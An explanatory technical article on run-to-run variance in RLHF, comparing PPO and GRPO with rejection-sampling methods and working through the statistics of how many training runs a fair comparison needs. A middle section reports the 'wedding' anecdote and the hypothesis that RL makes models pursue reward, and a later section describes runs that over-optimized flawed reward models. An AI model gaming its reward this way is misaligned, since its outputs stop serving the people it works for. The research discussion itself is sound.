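# Run-to-run variance in RLHF and the number of runs needed to compare it with rejection sampling

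## RL and rejection sampling as two uses of the same reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it where a good answer is easier to recognize than to define. Nobody can write a formula for a faithful summary, for example, but most people can pick the better of two summaries. A second model learns to predict those choices and assigns each answer a number, called the reward. Reinforcement learning (RL) then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards.

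Rejection sampling is a simpler way to use a reward than RL. It samples several answers to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and either returns that answer to the user or trains the model on it. Because it can use the same reward, prompts and starting model as RL, it is the natural baseline for measuring what RL itself does to a model. But two RL runs with identical settings can produce models that behave differently, so a difference between one RL-trained model and one model trained by rejection sampling may be due to chance.

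### The RLHF pipeline

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system for summarizing Reddit posts. Their pipeline has the usual three steps. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a pretrained model to predict each next token, or word fragment, of human-written summaries.

Next, labelers compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. For a post $x$, a chosen summary $y_c$ and a rejected summary $y_r$, training minimizes

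$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

where $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeler prefers that summary, and a lead of three points to 95%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

In the last step the language model, which RL researchers call the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes completions and receives scores for them. The objective is

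$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\,\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes completion $y$ to prompt $x$. The logarithm, averaged over completions, is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the SFT model's. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation and is least reliable on text unlike its training data. Without the penalty, the policy can end up writing completions that score well but that no person would choose.

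When a program can check the answer, a verifier can replace the reward model. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on counting problems that each have a single integer answer. The reward was 1 for a correct completion and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta$ was zero.

### What PPO and GRPO do

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used in early RLHF, is one way to maximize the objective. It works in small steps. The policy generates a batch of completions, and a separate value model estimates how much reward to expect. The advantage is the actual reward minus this estimate. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one passes a set limit in the direction the advantage favors, PPO removes the incentive to push it further. The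 updated policy then generates a new batch.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps this loop and drops the value model. It samples several completions for each prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In a group of eight completions with two correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct completion has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt at that step. Chaudhry used eight prompts per step, eight completions per prompt and 300 steps, for a total of 19,200 completions, and sampled each batch from the current policy.

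### Three kinds of rejection sampling

Best-of-n sampling involves no training. The starting model generates n completions to a user's prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. This takes extra compute for every answer instead of for a training run. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, one can still measure how far the selected answers are from the starting model in KL terms. That makes best-of-n a usable baseline for PPO.

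Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) turns the selection into training data. In the procedure that Lambert sets out, the starting model writes N completions to each of M prompts, the reward model scores all of them, a rule picks the winners, and ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains the starting model on the winners. (OpenAI's "reinforcement fine-tuning" has the same abbreviation and is something else.)

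The rule for selecting completions affects how many each prompt contributes to the training data. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four completions each. Taking the best completion per prompt keeps scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best overall keeps two completions for the third prompt and none for the fifth, whose best score was 0.6. Keeping every completion that a verifier marks correct also favors easier prompts. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct completion from a set of 100 prompts, 34 of them hard for the starting model, and only 595 of the 7,961 kept completions came from the hard ones.

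Iterated RFT repeats the cycle, with each round sampling from the model the previous round produced. Chaudhry's version used three rounds, with 64 completions per prompt in each.

| Method | What the reward changes | Who writes the samples | Effect of a low-scoring sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The choice of answer, not the model | Starting model | None |
| Single-round RFT | The model's weights | Starting model, once | None |
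| Iterated RFT | The model's weights | Latest model, once per round | None |
| PPO, GRPO | The model's weights | Current model, at every step | The model becomes less likely to write it |

RFT can therefore share RL's prompts, reward and starting model, but it does not learn from bad samples or draw new data from the current model at every step. Iterated RFT adds a little fresh data. In Chaudhry's experiment, it refreshed its sampling model three times, while GRPO did so 300 times.

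The distance between the methods is smaller at the start of training than the table suggests. Leave out the KL penalty and let the reward be 1 or 0. The direction in which RL moves the weights is then

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

and wrong completions contribute nothing to the right-hand side. What remains is the direction of supervised fine-tuning on the correct completions. So the very first update is the same on average, up to its size and to details such as GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. (Subtracting the group mean leaves this average alone, though it does make individual updates less noisy.) After that the methods part. RFT goes on fitting text that the old model wrote, while RL samples again, and a habit that has become slightly more common turns up more often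 in the next batch, where the reward can strengthen it again.

### The claim about "directedness"

Whether that loop gives RL-trained models a distinctive character is an open question in AI safety. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) lists as one problem that RL makes a model more goal-directed than the pretrained model it came from. It illustrates this with a story from Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI. A model there, trained hard on a reward for positive sentiment, came to treat wedding parties as the most positive subject and steered to them from any prompt. The post at first treats the story as weak evidence for the worrying hypothesis that a model may learn to pursue reward as such. The commenter TurnTrout objected that the story shows only a model that nearly always brings up weddings, and that it does not follow that the model pursues reward "by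 any means necessary".

Charbel-Raphaël's own verdict is milder than the entry in the list. To him, the wedding habit looks like a problem of repetition and lost diversity, and only an attractor that was harmful in itself and that RL had strengthened would change his mind. He also makes the claim at issue here, that models that result from RL "shouldn't be more directed than rejection sampling".

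The post gives no argument for this, but one is available. If the policy could represent any distribution at all, the objective above would have an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the SFT model's own distribution, reweighted toward high reward. Rejection sampling in its original sense, from computational statistics, can draw from exactly this distribution by sampling from the SFT model and accepting each completion with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. In theory, perfectly optimized RL and perfectly executed rejection sampling therefore produce the same behavior, and any flaws in it come from the reward.

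Actual training differs from both ideals. If the SFT model mentions a wedding once in a million answers about tax returns, best-of-16 will almost never find one to select, but RL can make a rare theme common over hundreds of updates. PPO and GRPO also stop well before reaching an exact solution, and where they stop depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and chance. The mathematics therefore makes the claim plausible but can't prove or disprove it for the models people train.

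The wedding model is only an anecdote and can't settle the claim, because no matching model was trained by rejection sampling on the same sentiment reward. Comparing two released models is not much better, since they usually differ in starting model, data and reward as well as in method. Testing the claim requires a controlled comparison that varies only the training method. It also requires a measurable proxy for "directed", such as the share of answers that collapse onto one theme or that flatter the user's stated opinion.

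### What 12% against 8% cannot tell

A run is one complete training of a model from a fixed starting checkpoint. A seed is the number that fixes a program's pseudo-random choices, such as the order of the data and which completions the model samples. An arm is all the runs that share one method and one rule for setting its configuration. Chaudhry's main experiment has six arms (two methods crossed with three prompt sets), with three seeds in each.

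How much of the randomness three seeds capture depends on which steps are repeated for each seed. Huang and colleagues trained SFT, reward and PPO models with four seeds at each of three model sizes. In Chaudhry's single-round RFT arms, all runs used the same set of completions sampled from the starting model, so the spread between seeds reflects variation in fine-tuning but not in sampling. Each GRPO run sampled its own completions.

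Suppose a laboratory trains one model with RL and one with RFT, then tests both for a failure such as agreeing with a user's false statement. The RL model fails in 60 of 500 answers (12%) and the RFT model in 40 of 500 (8%). The uncertainty from testing a finite number of answers, called evaluation noise, gives the difference a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. A standard significance test gives a p-value near 0.04, which many papers would report as a significant effect.

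The test supports a conclusion only about these two models, but the laboratory wanted to compare the two methods. That comparison depends on how much the failure rate would change if the laboratory trained each model again. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 3 points for both methods, two single runs will differ by 4 points or more about a third of the time, even when the methods have the same average failure rate. If the standard deviation is 1 point, that happens about once in 200 tries. The observed rates of 12% and 8% don't show which case applies, because one run per method gives no information about the spread between runs. Testing 50,000 answers per model would reduce the evaluation noise to 0.2 points, but it would still measure only these two models, not the variation between runs.

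A false positive is concluding that the methods differ when their averages are equal, and a false negative is missing a difference that exists. Power is the probability that an experiment detects a true difference of a given size, or one minus the false-negative rate for that size. Suppose RL averages 12% and RFT 8%, again with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, which the laboratory knows from earlier work. If it compares one run of each method, it must require a gap of at least 8.3 points before concluding that the methods differ, to keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The experiment then has a power of about 16% to detect the true 4-point difference.

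False negatives matter especially here because the Compendium claims that RL adds nothing. An experiment with low power will usually show no significant difference, whether or not there is one, and a reader may take that result as support for the claim. In the same example, RL is the worse method by 4 points, but in about one pair of runs in six the RFT model would fail more often than the RL model.

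The two percentages also don't show how each model was produced. The laboratory may have tried twenty learning rates for one method and only a default for the other, or trained the RL model much further from the starting checkpoint. Extra runs of the same two configurations would shrink the error bar but would not remove such an imbalance.

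## Why identically configured RL runs end differently

Identically configured RL runs diverge partly because training of any kind involves thousands of random choices. In RL, the model also generates its own training data, so a small difference at one step changes the text it learns from at the next.

### Where chance enters a run

Some randomness enters before the first step, because training often adds weights that the starting checkpoint lacks. PPO needs a value model, and Lambert lists three ways to get one: copy the reward model, attach an output layer with random weights (a value head) to an earlier checkpoint, or start the whole network from random weights. Only copying adds no new randomness, and it is the standard choice. OpenAI copied the reward model for InstructGPT, the early RLHF system described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022),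 and *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, does the same. In preliminary experiments for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework that simulates human feedback, starting from the reward model gave much higher reward than starting from the SFT model. Huang and colleagues add that it can greatly improve the first gradients that reach the policy. GRPO has no value model, but many GRPO and RFT runs train low-rank adapters, which are pairs of small matrices that sit beside the frozen weights, and one matrix in each pair usually starts with random numbers.

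The training code then uses the seed to shuffle the prompts, which determines their order and which ones share a step. PPO code often shuffles the data again within each step. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) point out in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* that the original PPO implementation splits each batch of experience into single actions and randomly assigns them to smaller batches, a detail the PPO paper does not mention.

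Next the model writes its completions, choosing each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. If it answers a prompt correctly 2% of the time, a GRPO group of eight completions has about a 15% chance of including at least one correct answer. So in roughly one run out of seven, the prompt affects the model's update at that step, usually through a single correct completion with an advantage of +2.6. Otherwise all eight rewards are zero and the prompt has no effect.

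Fixing the seed makes these draws repeatable only if the arithmetic repeats too, and on a GPU it may not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when the computer works from left to right, but 1 when it does the subtraction first. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes two ways the order changes on a GPU. Some operations add partial sums as they arrive, so even identical inputs can give different outputs. Others are deterministic but divide the work differently when the batch size changes. The error is tiny, but the program picks a token by comparing a random number with the model's probabilities. If the number falls close to the boundary between two tokens, a change in the last digit can select the other token,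 and the rest of the completion can then differ too.

The last source of variation is a mismatch between the program that writes completions, usually a fast inference engine such as vLLM, and the separate trainer that computes gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two assign different probabilities to the same token even with the same weights, because their low-level code, order of summation and numerical precision differ. The RL algorithm therefore assumes that completions come from the current policy when they come from a slightly different distribution. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* gives an example from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. While solving a math problem, the inference engine continued "The problem states" with "that", but the trainer's most probable token there was a colon with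 line breaks.

That paper measures the effect with a purpose-built engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. When a 30-billion-parameter model was trained with vLLM, the training reward climbed to 0.574 and then, after step 280, fell to 0.255. With VeXact it reached 0.753. In GRPO runs on a smaller model, VeXact held the reward at about 0.93, while vLLM ended near zero or near 0.4, depending on which program supplied the old probabilities for PPO's ratio. Because these experiments vary the engine, they show that a mismatch can ruin a run, but not how much it makes repeated runs differ. Two runs on the same software share the mismatch, so it widens the gap between them only if one collapses earlier or more severely than the other.

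| Source of chance | In an RL run | In single-round RFT | Does fixing the seed remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights | Once, at the start | Once, at the start | Yes |
| Order of prompts or examples | Every step | Every fine-tuning step | Yes |
| Sampled completions | Every step, from the current model | Once, from the starting model | Only if the arithmetic repeats |
| GPU arithmetic | Every step | Every step | No |
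| Sampling and training software | Every step, and it biases the update | Once, and it affects only which text enters the data | No |

Fixing the seed lets a laboratory reproduce a run exactly, but the repeats still count as one run because they give no information about how runs with other seeds would end.

### The feedback loop

One line of notation shows what RL adds to this list. At step $t$ the weights change by

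$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\hat g(\theta_t, Y_t), \qquad Y_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}$$

where $Y_t$ is the batch of completions, $\hat g$ the gradient that the trainer computes from it and $\eta$ the learning rate. The weights appear twice, once in the gradient and once in the distribution that supplies the data. In single-round RFT the second dependence is missing, because every $Y_t$ comes from a fixed set.

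A toy example shows how this can turn luck into a habit. Suppose a model brings up theme A in 5% of its answers and theme B in another 5%, that both earn a reward of 1, and that all other answers earn 0. The reward favors neither theme. By luck, the first few batches leave A at 6% and B at 4%. Let the policy be a simple table with one adjustable score for each kind of answer, and leave out the KL penalty. On average, the policy gradient then moves the odds between the themes by

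$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_A}{p_B} = (p_A - p_B)(1 - J)$$

where $J = p_A + p_B$ is the average reward. A's lead grows for as long as some answers still fail, because A turns up more often and so collects more reinforcement. By the time the average reward reaches 0.9, A accounts for 82% of the rewarded answers, and at 0.99 for 92%. In a run with the opposite luck, B takes over in the same way.

The two runs would have the same reward curve and similar scores on a test of how far answers concentrate on a single theme. On a test that counts one particular theme, such as weddings, they would look like products of different methods. How much RL runs appear to differ therefore depends on what the laboratory measures, and runs with the same reward can behave differently.

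Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set counteracts such drift because it changes each score in the table in proportion to $q - p$, the gap between an answer's share of the training data and its share of the model's current output. If the model produces A more often than the training data does, the gap is negative and training lowers A's score. Suppose the starting model, with both themes at 5%, generates 6,400 completions. About 640 of them are rewarded, and in 95% of such samples A's share of the 640 is within 4 percentage points of 50%. RFT passes this sampling error on to the model without enlarging it.

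Iterated RFT falls between the two. The target stays fixed within a round, but the model trained in that round generates the target for the next. If the model favors A by chance, that lead carries over into the new data, and sampling adds a new error once per round rather than at every step. If each round fits its data well, errors in the toy example should accumulate without the self-reinforcing growth of the RL case.

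In a real network, unlike in a table, strengthening one answer changes the probability of many others. A KL penalty also weakens the loop, since it favors the SFT model's original balance between equally rewarded answers. When one kind of answer earns clearly more reward than the rest, the loop can bring runs together, because each run moves toward that kind of answer. Based on the toy example, runs should therefore diverge most when different answers earn similar rewards, or when the better answer is so rare that finding it takes luck.

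Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) provide some experimental support for the principle in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They trained small Qwen3 models for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle where the player must reach a target number by arithmetic, with three runs per configuration. They then measured how far the resulting models were from normally trained ones, using the KL divergence between two independent normal runs as the unit to account for run-to-run variation.

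Li and colleagues disturbed the sampler in two ways. They either rounded its weights to 8 bits or left it stale, keeping its initial weights throughout while the trainer's weights changed. With the same correction method, the rounded sampler left the smaller model 0.5 units from normal training at step 20 and 0.8 at step 40, while the stale sampler left it 3.9 units away at step 20 and 32 at step 40. Without correction, the stale sampler reduced test accuracy to 0.2%, below the untrained model's 8.2%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of each error. Rounding produces a roughly constant error. The gap between a stale sampler and the trainer comes from the trainer's own updates, so any bias that remains after correction enlarges the next update, which widens the gap further.

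A sampler that never refreshes is an extreme case, so we can infer little from these figures about the size of the effect in an ordinary run. It is also unclear whether numerical error stays constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch changes with gradient noise and the model's path through training, and reports that lowering the learning rate after a surge in response length suppresses the mismatch. Li and colleagues kept their runs short to measure them before any collapse, so they could have missed a slower change.

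### Noise in an update and spread between runs

"Variance" has two meanings in RL research. Gradient variance is how much the update at a single step would differ if the model generated another batch of completions with the same weights. Run-to-run variance is the spread of final scores across complete runs. A laboratory can estimate gradient variance within one run by comparing the gradients from different parts of a batch, but it needs several runs to estimate run-to-run variance.

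Many parts of PPO and GRPO are meant to reduce gradient variance. Subtracting a value estimate or a group mean reduces it, as does using a larger batch. Some ways of reducing variance also add bias. Andrychowicz and colleagues describe this trade-off for tasks with rewards at many steps. In such tasks, the algorithm can add up actual rewards over more steps, which raises the variance, or rely on the value model's estimate sooner, which raises the bias.

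Lower gradient variance usually helps, but it doesn't determine how far apart the runs end. Let $\delta_t$ be a run's deviation from the average path after $t$ steps, and suppose that each step adds fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$ with standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1+\lambda)\,\delta_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The feedback $\lambda$ is the fraction by which each training step changes an existing deviation. If each step corrects 1% of the deviation ($\lambda = -0.01$), the standard deviation between runs after 300 steps is about $7\sigma$. It is $17\sigma$ without feedback and $139\sigma$ if each step enlarges the deviation by 1%. The same noise per update can produce spreads that differ by a factor of 20, and a smooth training curve does not show which case applies.

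### The evidence from simulated robots

RL researchers documented this problem on simulated robots well before RLHF became common. Their experiments show what repeated runs can uncover, but the sizes of the effects may not carry over to language models, because a robot's policy usually starts from random weights, while RLHF starts from a trained model. The next section gives the measured spreads for language models.

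Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that explicitly limits the KL divergence of each update. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group's learning curves. The two averages differed so much that a reader would have taken them for different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

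Those two numbers, the t-statistic of −9.09 and the p-value, are averages over t-tests at many points along the training curve. In a single test comparing five runs with five others, that t-statistic would give a p-value of about 0.00002. An average of p-values can't be interpreted as a p-value. Testing at many points also isn't equivalent to running many experiments, because a run that is ahead at one point tends to be ahead at the next.

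Henderson and colleagues used the same configuration for all ten runs, so both groups of five came from one distribution, and any significant difference between them is a false positive. A sound test at the 5% level gives a false positive in about one in 20 such comparisons. The researchers report in the supplement that they split the runs at random, but there are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and a single split can't show how often a gap of this size occurs. Their claim that seeds alone can create "statistically different distributions" goes too far, but they did show that the average of five runs can differ greatly from the average of another five.

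That cast doubt on much of the literature, since their survey lists seven works that relied on three to nine runs or reported only the best two, three or five. The spread depended heavily on the task. Five PPO runs on HalfCheetah averaged 2,201 points with a standard error of 323, which implies a run-to-run standard deviation of about 720, a third of the average. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the same calculation gives 139 points, or 5% of the average.

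Henderson and colleagues also compared three public implementations of TRPO on HalfCheetah with the same hyperparameters. Their average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205. Two papers can therefore report the same algorithm and settings even though the code behind them behaves quite differently.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, examined how much such code details contribute. They found nine additions in the standard PPO code that the PPO paper omits or barely describes, such as dividing rewards by a running standard deviation and lowering the learning rate during training. For four of them they tried all 16 on-off combinations on two tasks, with five seeds at each learning rate in a grid, and compared the combinations at their best learning rates. Reward scaling, the learning-rate schedule and the initialization of the network each had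 a large effect. They then gave the details to TRPO and took them away from PPO, training at least 80 agents for each average:

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with code details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

As people normally ran the two algorithms, PPO beat TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d. Without the code details, PPO was 56 points behind. On all three tasks, the largest effect of the details exceeded the largest effect of the algorithm. Engstrom and colleagues also say that, once the details are equal, the choice of algorithm does not seem to matter significantly. Their Humanoid result contradicts this, because with the details in both, TRPO beat PPO by 224 points and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

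The 80 agents were necessary because PPO's scores vary so much between runs. The reported intervals imply a run-to-run standard deviation of around 600 points on Walker2d. With five agents per average, the 557-point effect of the code details would have had a standard error of about 385, and the experiment could easily have missed it.

Code details are the same in every run of a given program, so their effect isn't due to chance. More seeds can't remove that effect, just as they can't correct for unequal tuning. Code details matter here because comparing RL with RFT usually also means comparing two programs.

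Andrychowicz and colleagues studied the same problem on a larger scale. They built more than 50 design choices into one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They varied related settings together at random because choices such as learning rate and batch size interact. Starting the policy with smaller weights in its last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, though papers rarely mention this setting. Normalizing the value function was crucial on two robots and hurt performance on a third.

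Not all of these lessons transfer to language models. Normalizing advantages within each minibatch made little difference for the robots, but *AlpacaFarm* found that it destabilized PPO on a language model when the minibatches were small, and normalized over the whole batch instead.

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained three seeds per configuration and used the median score, so that one unusually good or bad run would not distort the ranking of settings. That suits a search across thousands of configurations. But the median of three runs doesn't show whether one of them failed, and someone choosing a training method may want to know how often runs fail.

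Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks in *CRAX*, a benchmark of simulated-robot tasks with safety limits. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval for the final score was about 90% of the average with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Most of the narrowing from three seeds to five comes from the usual formula, which halves the interval even when the runs vary just as much. The percentages also combine reward with safety cost, and when the average cost is close to zero, even a modest spread is a very large percentage of it.

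More troubling, the interval on two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not match them. On the hardest tasks the interval remained near 30% even with many seeds (the main text gives this figure for 20 seeds, an appendix for ten), because an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful. If one run in ten fails like this, a set of three seeds, the number in each of Chaudhry's arms, will include no failures 73% of the time, compared with 12% for a set of 20.

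## How much language-model post-training runs vary

How much a language model's scores vary depends on what researchers repeat. They can test the same model again, rerun training with the same seed, train with a new seed, or train a new reward model and run RL against it. A model's score may barely change between tests even if its training method produces very different results from seed to seed.

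### Repeating the test, the run and the reward model

When a laboratory tests the same model twice, the scores differ because the model samples different answers. The size of the difference depends on the tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, reports five tests of GPT-6 Astra on the same 50 desktop tasks. The agent fully solved 42 tasks in all five tests, two tasks in four of the five, and six tasks in none. If those frequencies are its true chances of success, the percentage of tasks it fully solves has a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across repeated tests. The standard deviation would be 7.1 points if the agent had a 50% chance of solving each task.

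Test scores tend to vary more between runs when the interactions are longer. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports tests of five Qwen and Llama models, with ten seeds each, on BFCL, a benchmark for calling software tools. Scores were fairly stable on single-turn tasks but deviated by up to about 3% on multi-turn tasks, because an early difference changes the calls that follow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports testing six coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which summarizes that work, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine tests. At the usual error rates (5% false positives, 80% power), this implies a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between tests of the same unchanged agent.

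In *LODESTAR*, Hsu, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared the effect of changing the training-data seed with that of rerunning training on the same seed. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write one short instruction, which was added to the prompts of a second model whose weights stayed fixed. They scored the second model's answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Three training-data seeds gave 0.5343, 0.5283 and 0.5390, a standard deviation of 0.0054. Rerunning training with the same seed changed the score by only 0.0010.

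One rerun is weak evidence, and this setup probably understates the effect of numerical noise. Only a short text passes from training to the test, so a rounding error in training that leaves the wording unchanged has no effect on the test. In ordinary RLHF, the model answers using the trained weights, so rounding errors in those weights can affect the test.

Reward models trained with different seeds also vary, even when their overall accuracy is nearly the same. Huang and colleagues trained reward models of three sizes, with four seeds for each size. The 1-billion-parameter models picked the summary that labelers preferred in 62.8% of validation pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points between seeds. The standard deviation was 3.1 points on one batch of those pairs and 1.3 points on summaries of news articles, which the training data did not include.

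A reward model ranks a given pair the same way every time, apart from rounding, so these spreads contain no evaluation noise. The models rank individual pairs differently, but these differences largely cancel out in overall accuracy. Two models that each rank 63% of pairs correctly could in principle differ on up to 74% of them. These differences matter because RL and rejection sampling both use the scores of individual answers.

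The scale of the scores also varies. In the 2.8-billion-parameter reward models, the standard deviation of the scores averaged 1.36 and differed between seeds by about 0.21. Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect on the RLHF objective as dividing the KL coefficient $\beta$ by that constant. So a fixed $\beta$ restrains the policy less when the reward model's scores are more spread out, to the extent that the extra spread is between answers to the same post. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores.

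### Why more test answers cannot replace runs

Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the run-to-run standard deviation and $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ the standard deviation of the score for a single test answer. If an arm has $n$ runs and the laboratory tests each on $m$ independent answers, the variance of the arm's average is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{arm mean}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2/m}{n}$$

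For a failure that either occurs or doesn't, $\sigma_{\text{eval}}^2 = p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the failure rate. At a rate of 10%, $\sigma_{\text{eval}}$ is 30 percentage points. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 3 points, the formula gives these standard errors:

| Runs | Answers per run | Answers in total | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 3.3 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 3.0 points |
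| 5 | 100 | 500 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 1.5 points |

A single run has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many test answers are used, because $m$ divides only the second term. Five runs with 100 answers each give a more precise average than one run with 50,000 answers.

Testing more answers per run helps when runs are very similar. The two terms are equal when $m = \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2/\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$, which is 100 answers in this example. If the run-to-run standard deviation were 0.5 points, they would be equal at 3,600 answers, and with 500 answers per run, most of the variation in measured scores would come from evaluation noise.

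For the same reason, a published spread between seeds can overstate $\sigma_{\text{run}}$. The observed variance between runs' scores estimates $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2/m$, so a laboratory has to subtract the second term to isolate the variance from training.

The formula assumes that answers are independent. Ten answers to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than one answer to each of ten prompts. Laboratories also usually test every run on the same prompts, so an unlucky choice of prompts affects all the runs, and adding runs won't average out the error. Much of that error cancels, however, when two arms are tested on the same prompts and compared.

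A shared reward model creates a similar problem. If all $n$ runs use one reward model, the variance becomes

$$\sigma_{\text{RM}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{eval}}^2/m}{n}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{RM}}$ is the standard deviation that comes from the reward model's seed. In a comparison of RL with RFT, both arms can use the same reward model, and whatever it does equally to both cancels. But RL may find and exploit a particular reward model's errors more thoroughly than RFT does, or less. The difference between the methods then depends on the reward model, and a laboratory can find out how much only by training several.

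### Measured spreads

The four-seed PPO reproduction by Huang and colleagues contains the clearest failures. At 1 billion parameters, two of the four runs ended with KL divergences of around 50 and 85 nats. Summaries in this experiment have at most 53 tokens, so 85 nats means that the policy assigned its own tokens, on average, about five times the probability that the SFT model did. One failed policy ran words together into long strings without spaces. In comparisons with human-written summaries, judged by GPT-3.5, these two runs won less than 20% of the time, while the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80%.

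Both failed runs reached a higher value of the RLHF objective than the other runs, even after the KL penalty, so a laboratory that chose its run by reward would have picked one of them. The reward models probably contributed to the failures. At this size they agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs on average, compared with 73% and 77% at the two larger sizes. If a reward model prefers the worse summary more often than not, a policy that optimizes it harder should produce worse summaries.

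We can't attribute the two failures to PPO's randomness alone, because the SFT, reward and PPO checkpoints that Huang and colleagues released carry the same four seed numbers. Each PPO run therefore seems to have had its own SFT and reward models, so the spread includes variation from all three stages. Two failures in four runs are also compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. Huang and colleagues describe over-optimization only at the smallest size, but four runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 50%.

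In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied ScaleRL, an RL recipe for math problems. They fitted a curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out prompts and compared methods by the ceiling the curve approaches as compute grows. From three independent runs, they estimated that ceiling's error margin at ±0.02 (2 percentage points). With 16 answers per prompt, sampling noise contributes at most 0.4 points to each measurement, so most of the margin must come from training and curve fitting.

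Some of their effects are much larger than the margin. For example, computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. But they designed ScaleRL to be stable, and they report that some of the alternatives they tried became unstable in longer training, so a margin measured on ScaleRL may be too narrow for those alternatives.

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, compared three near-replicates of an RL run that trains an 8-billion-parameter agent. The runs used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each completion's reward with the average reward of the other completions for the same prompt. The team exported checkpoints from different training steps and, in one run, used a different learning rate. Average scores on the core benchmarks ranged from 20.2% to 21.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.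 The standard deviation was 1.0 points on benchmarks the team had set aside during development.

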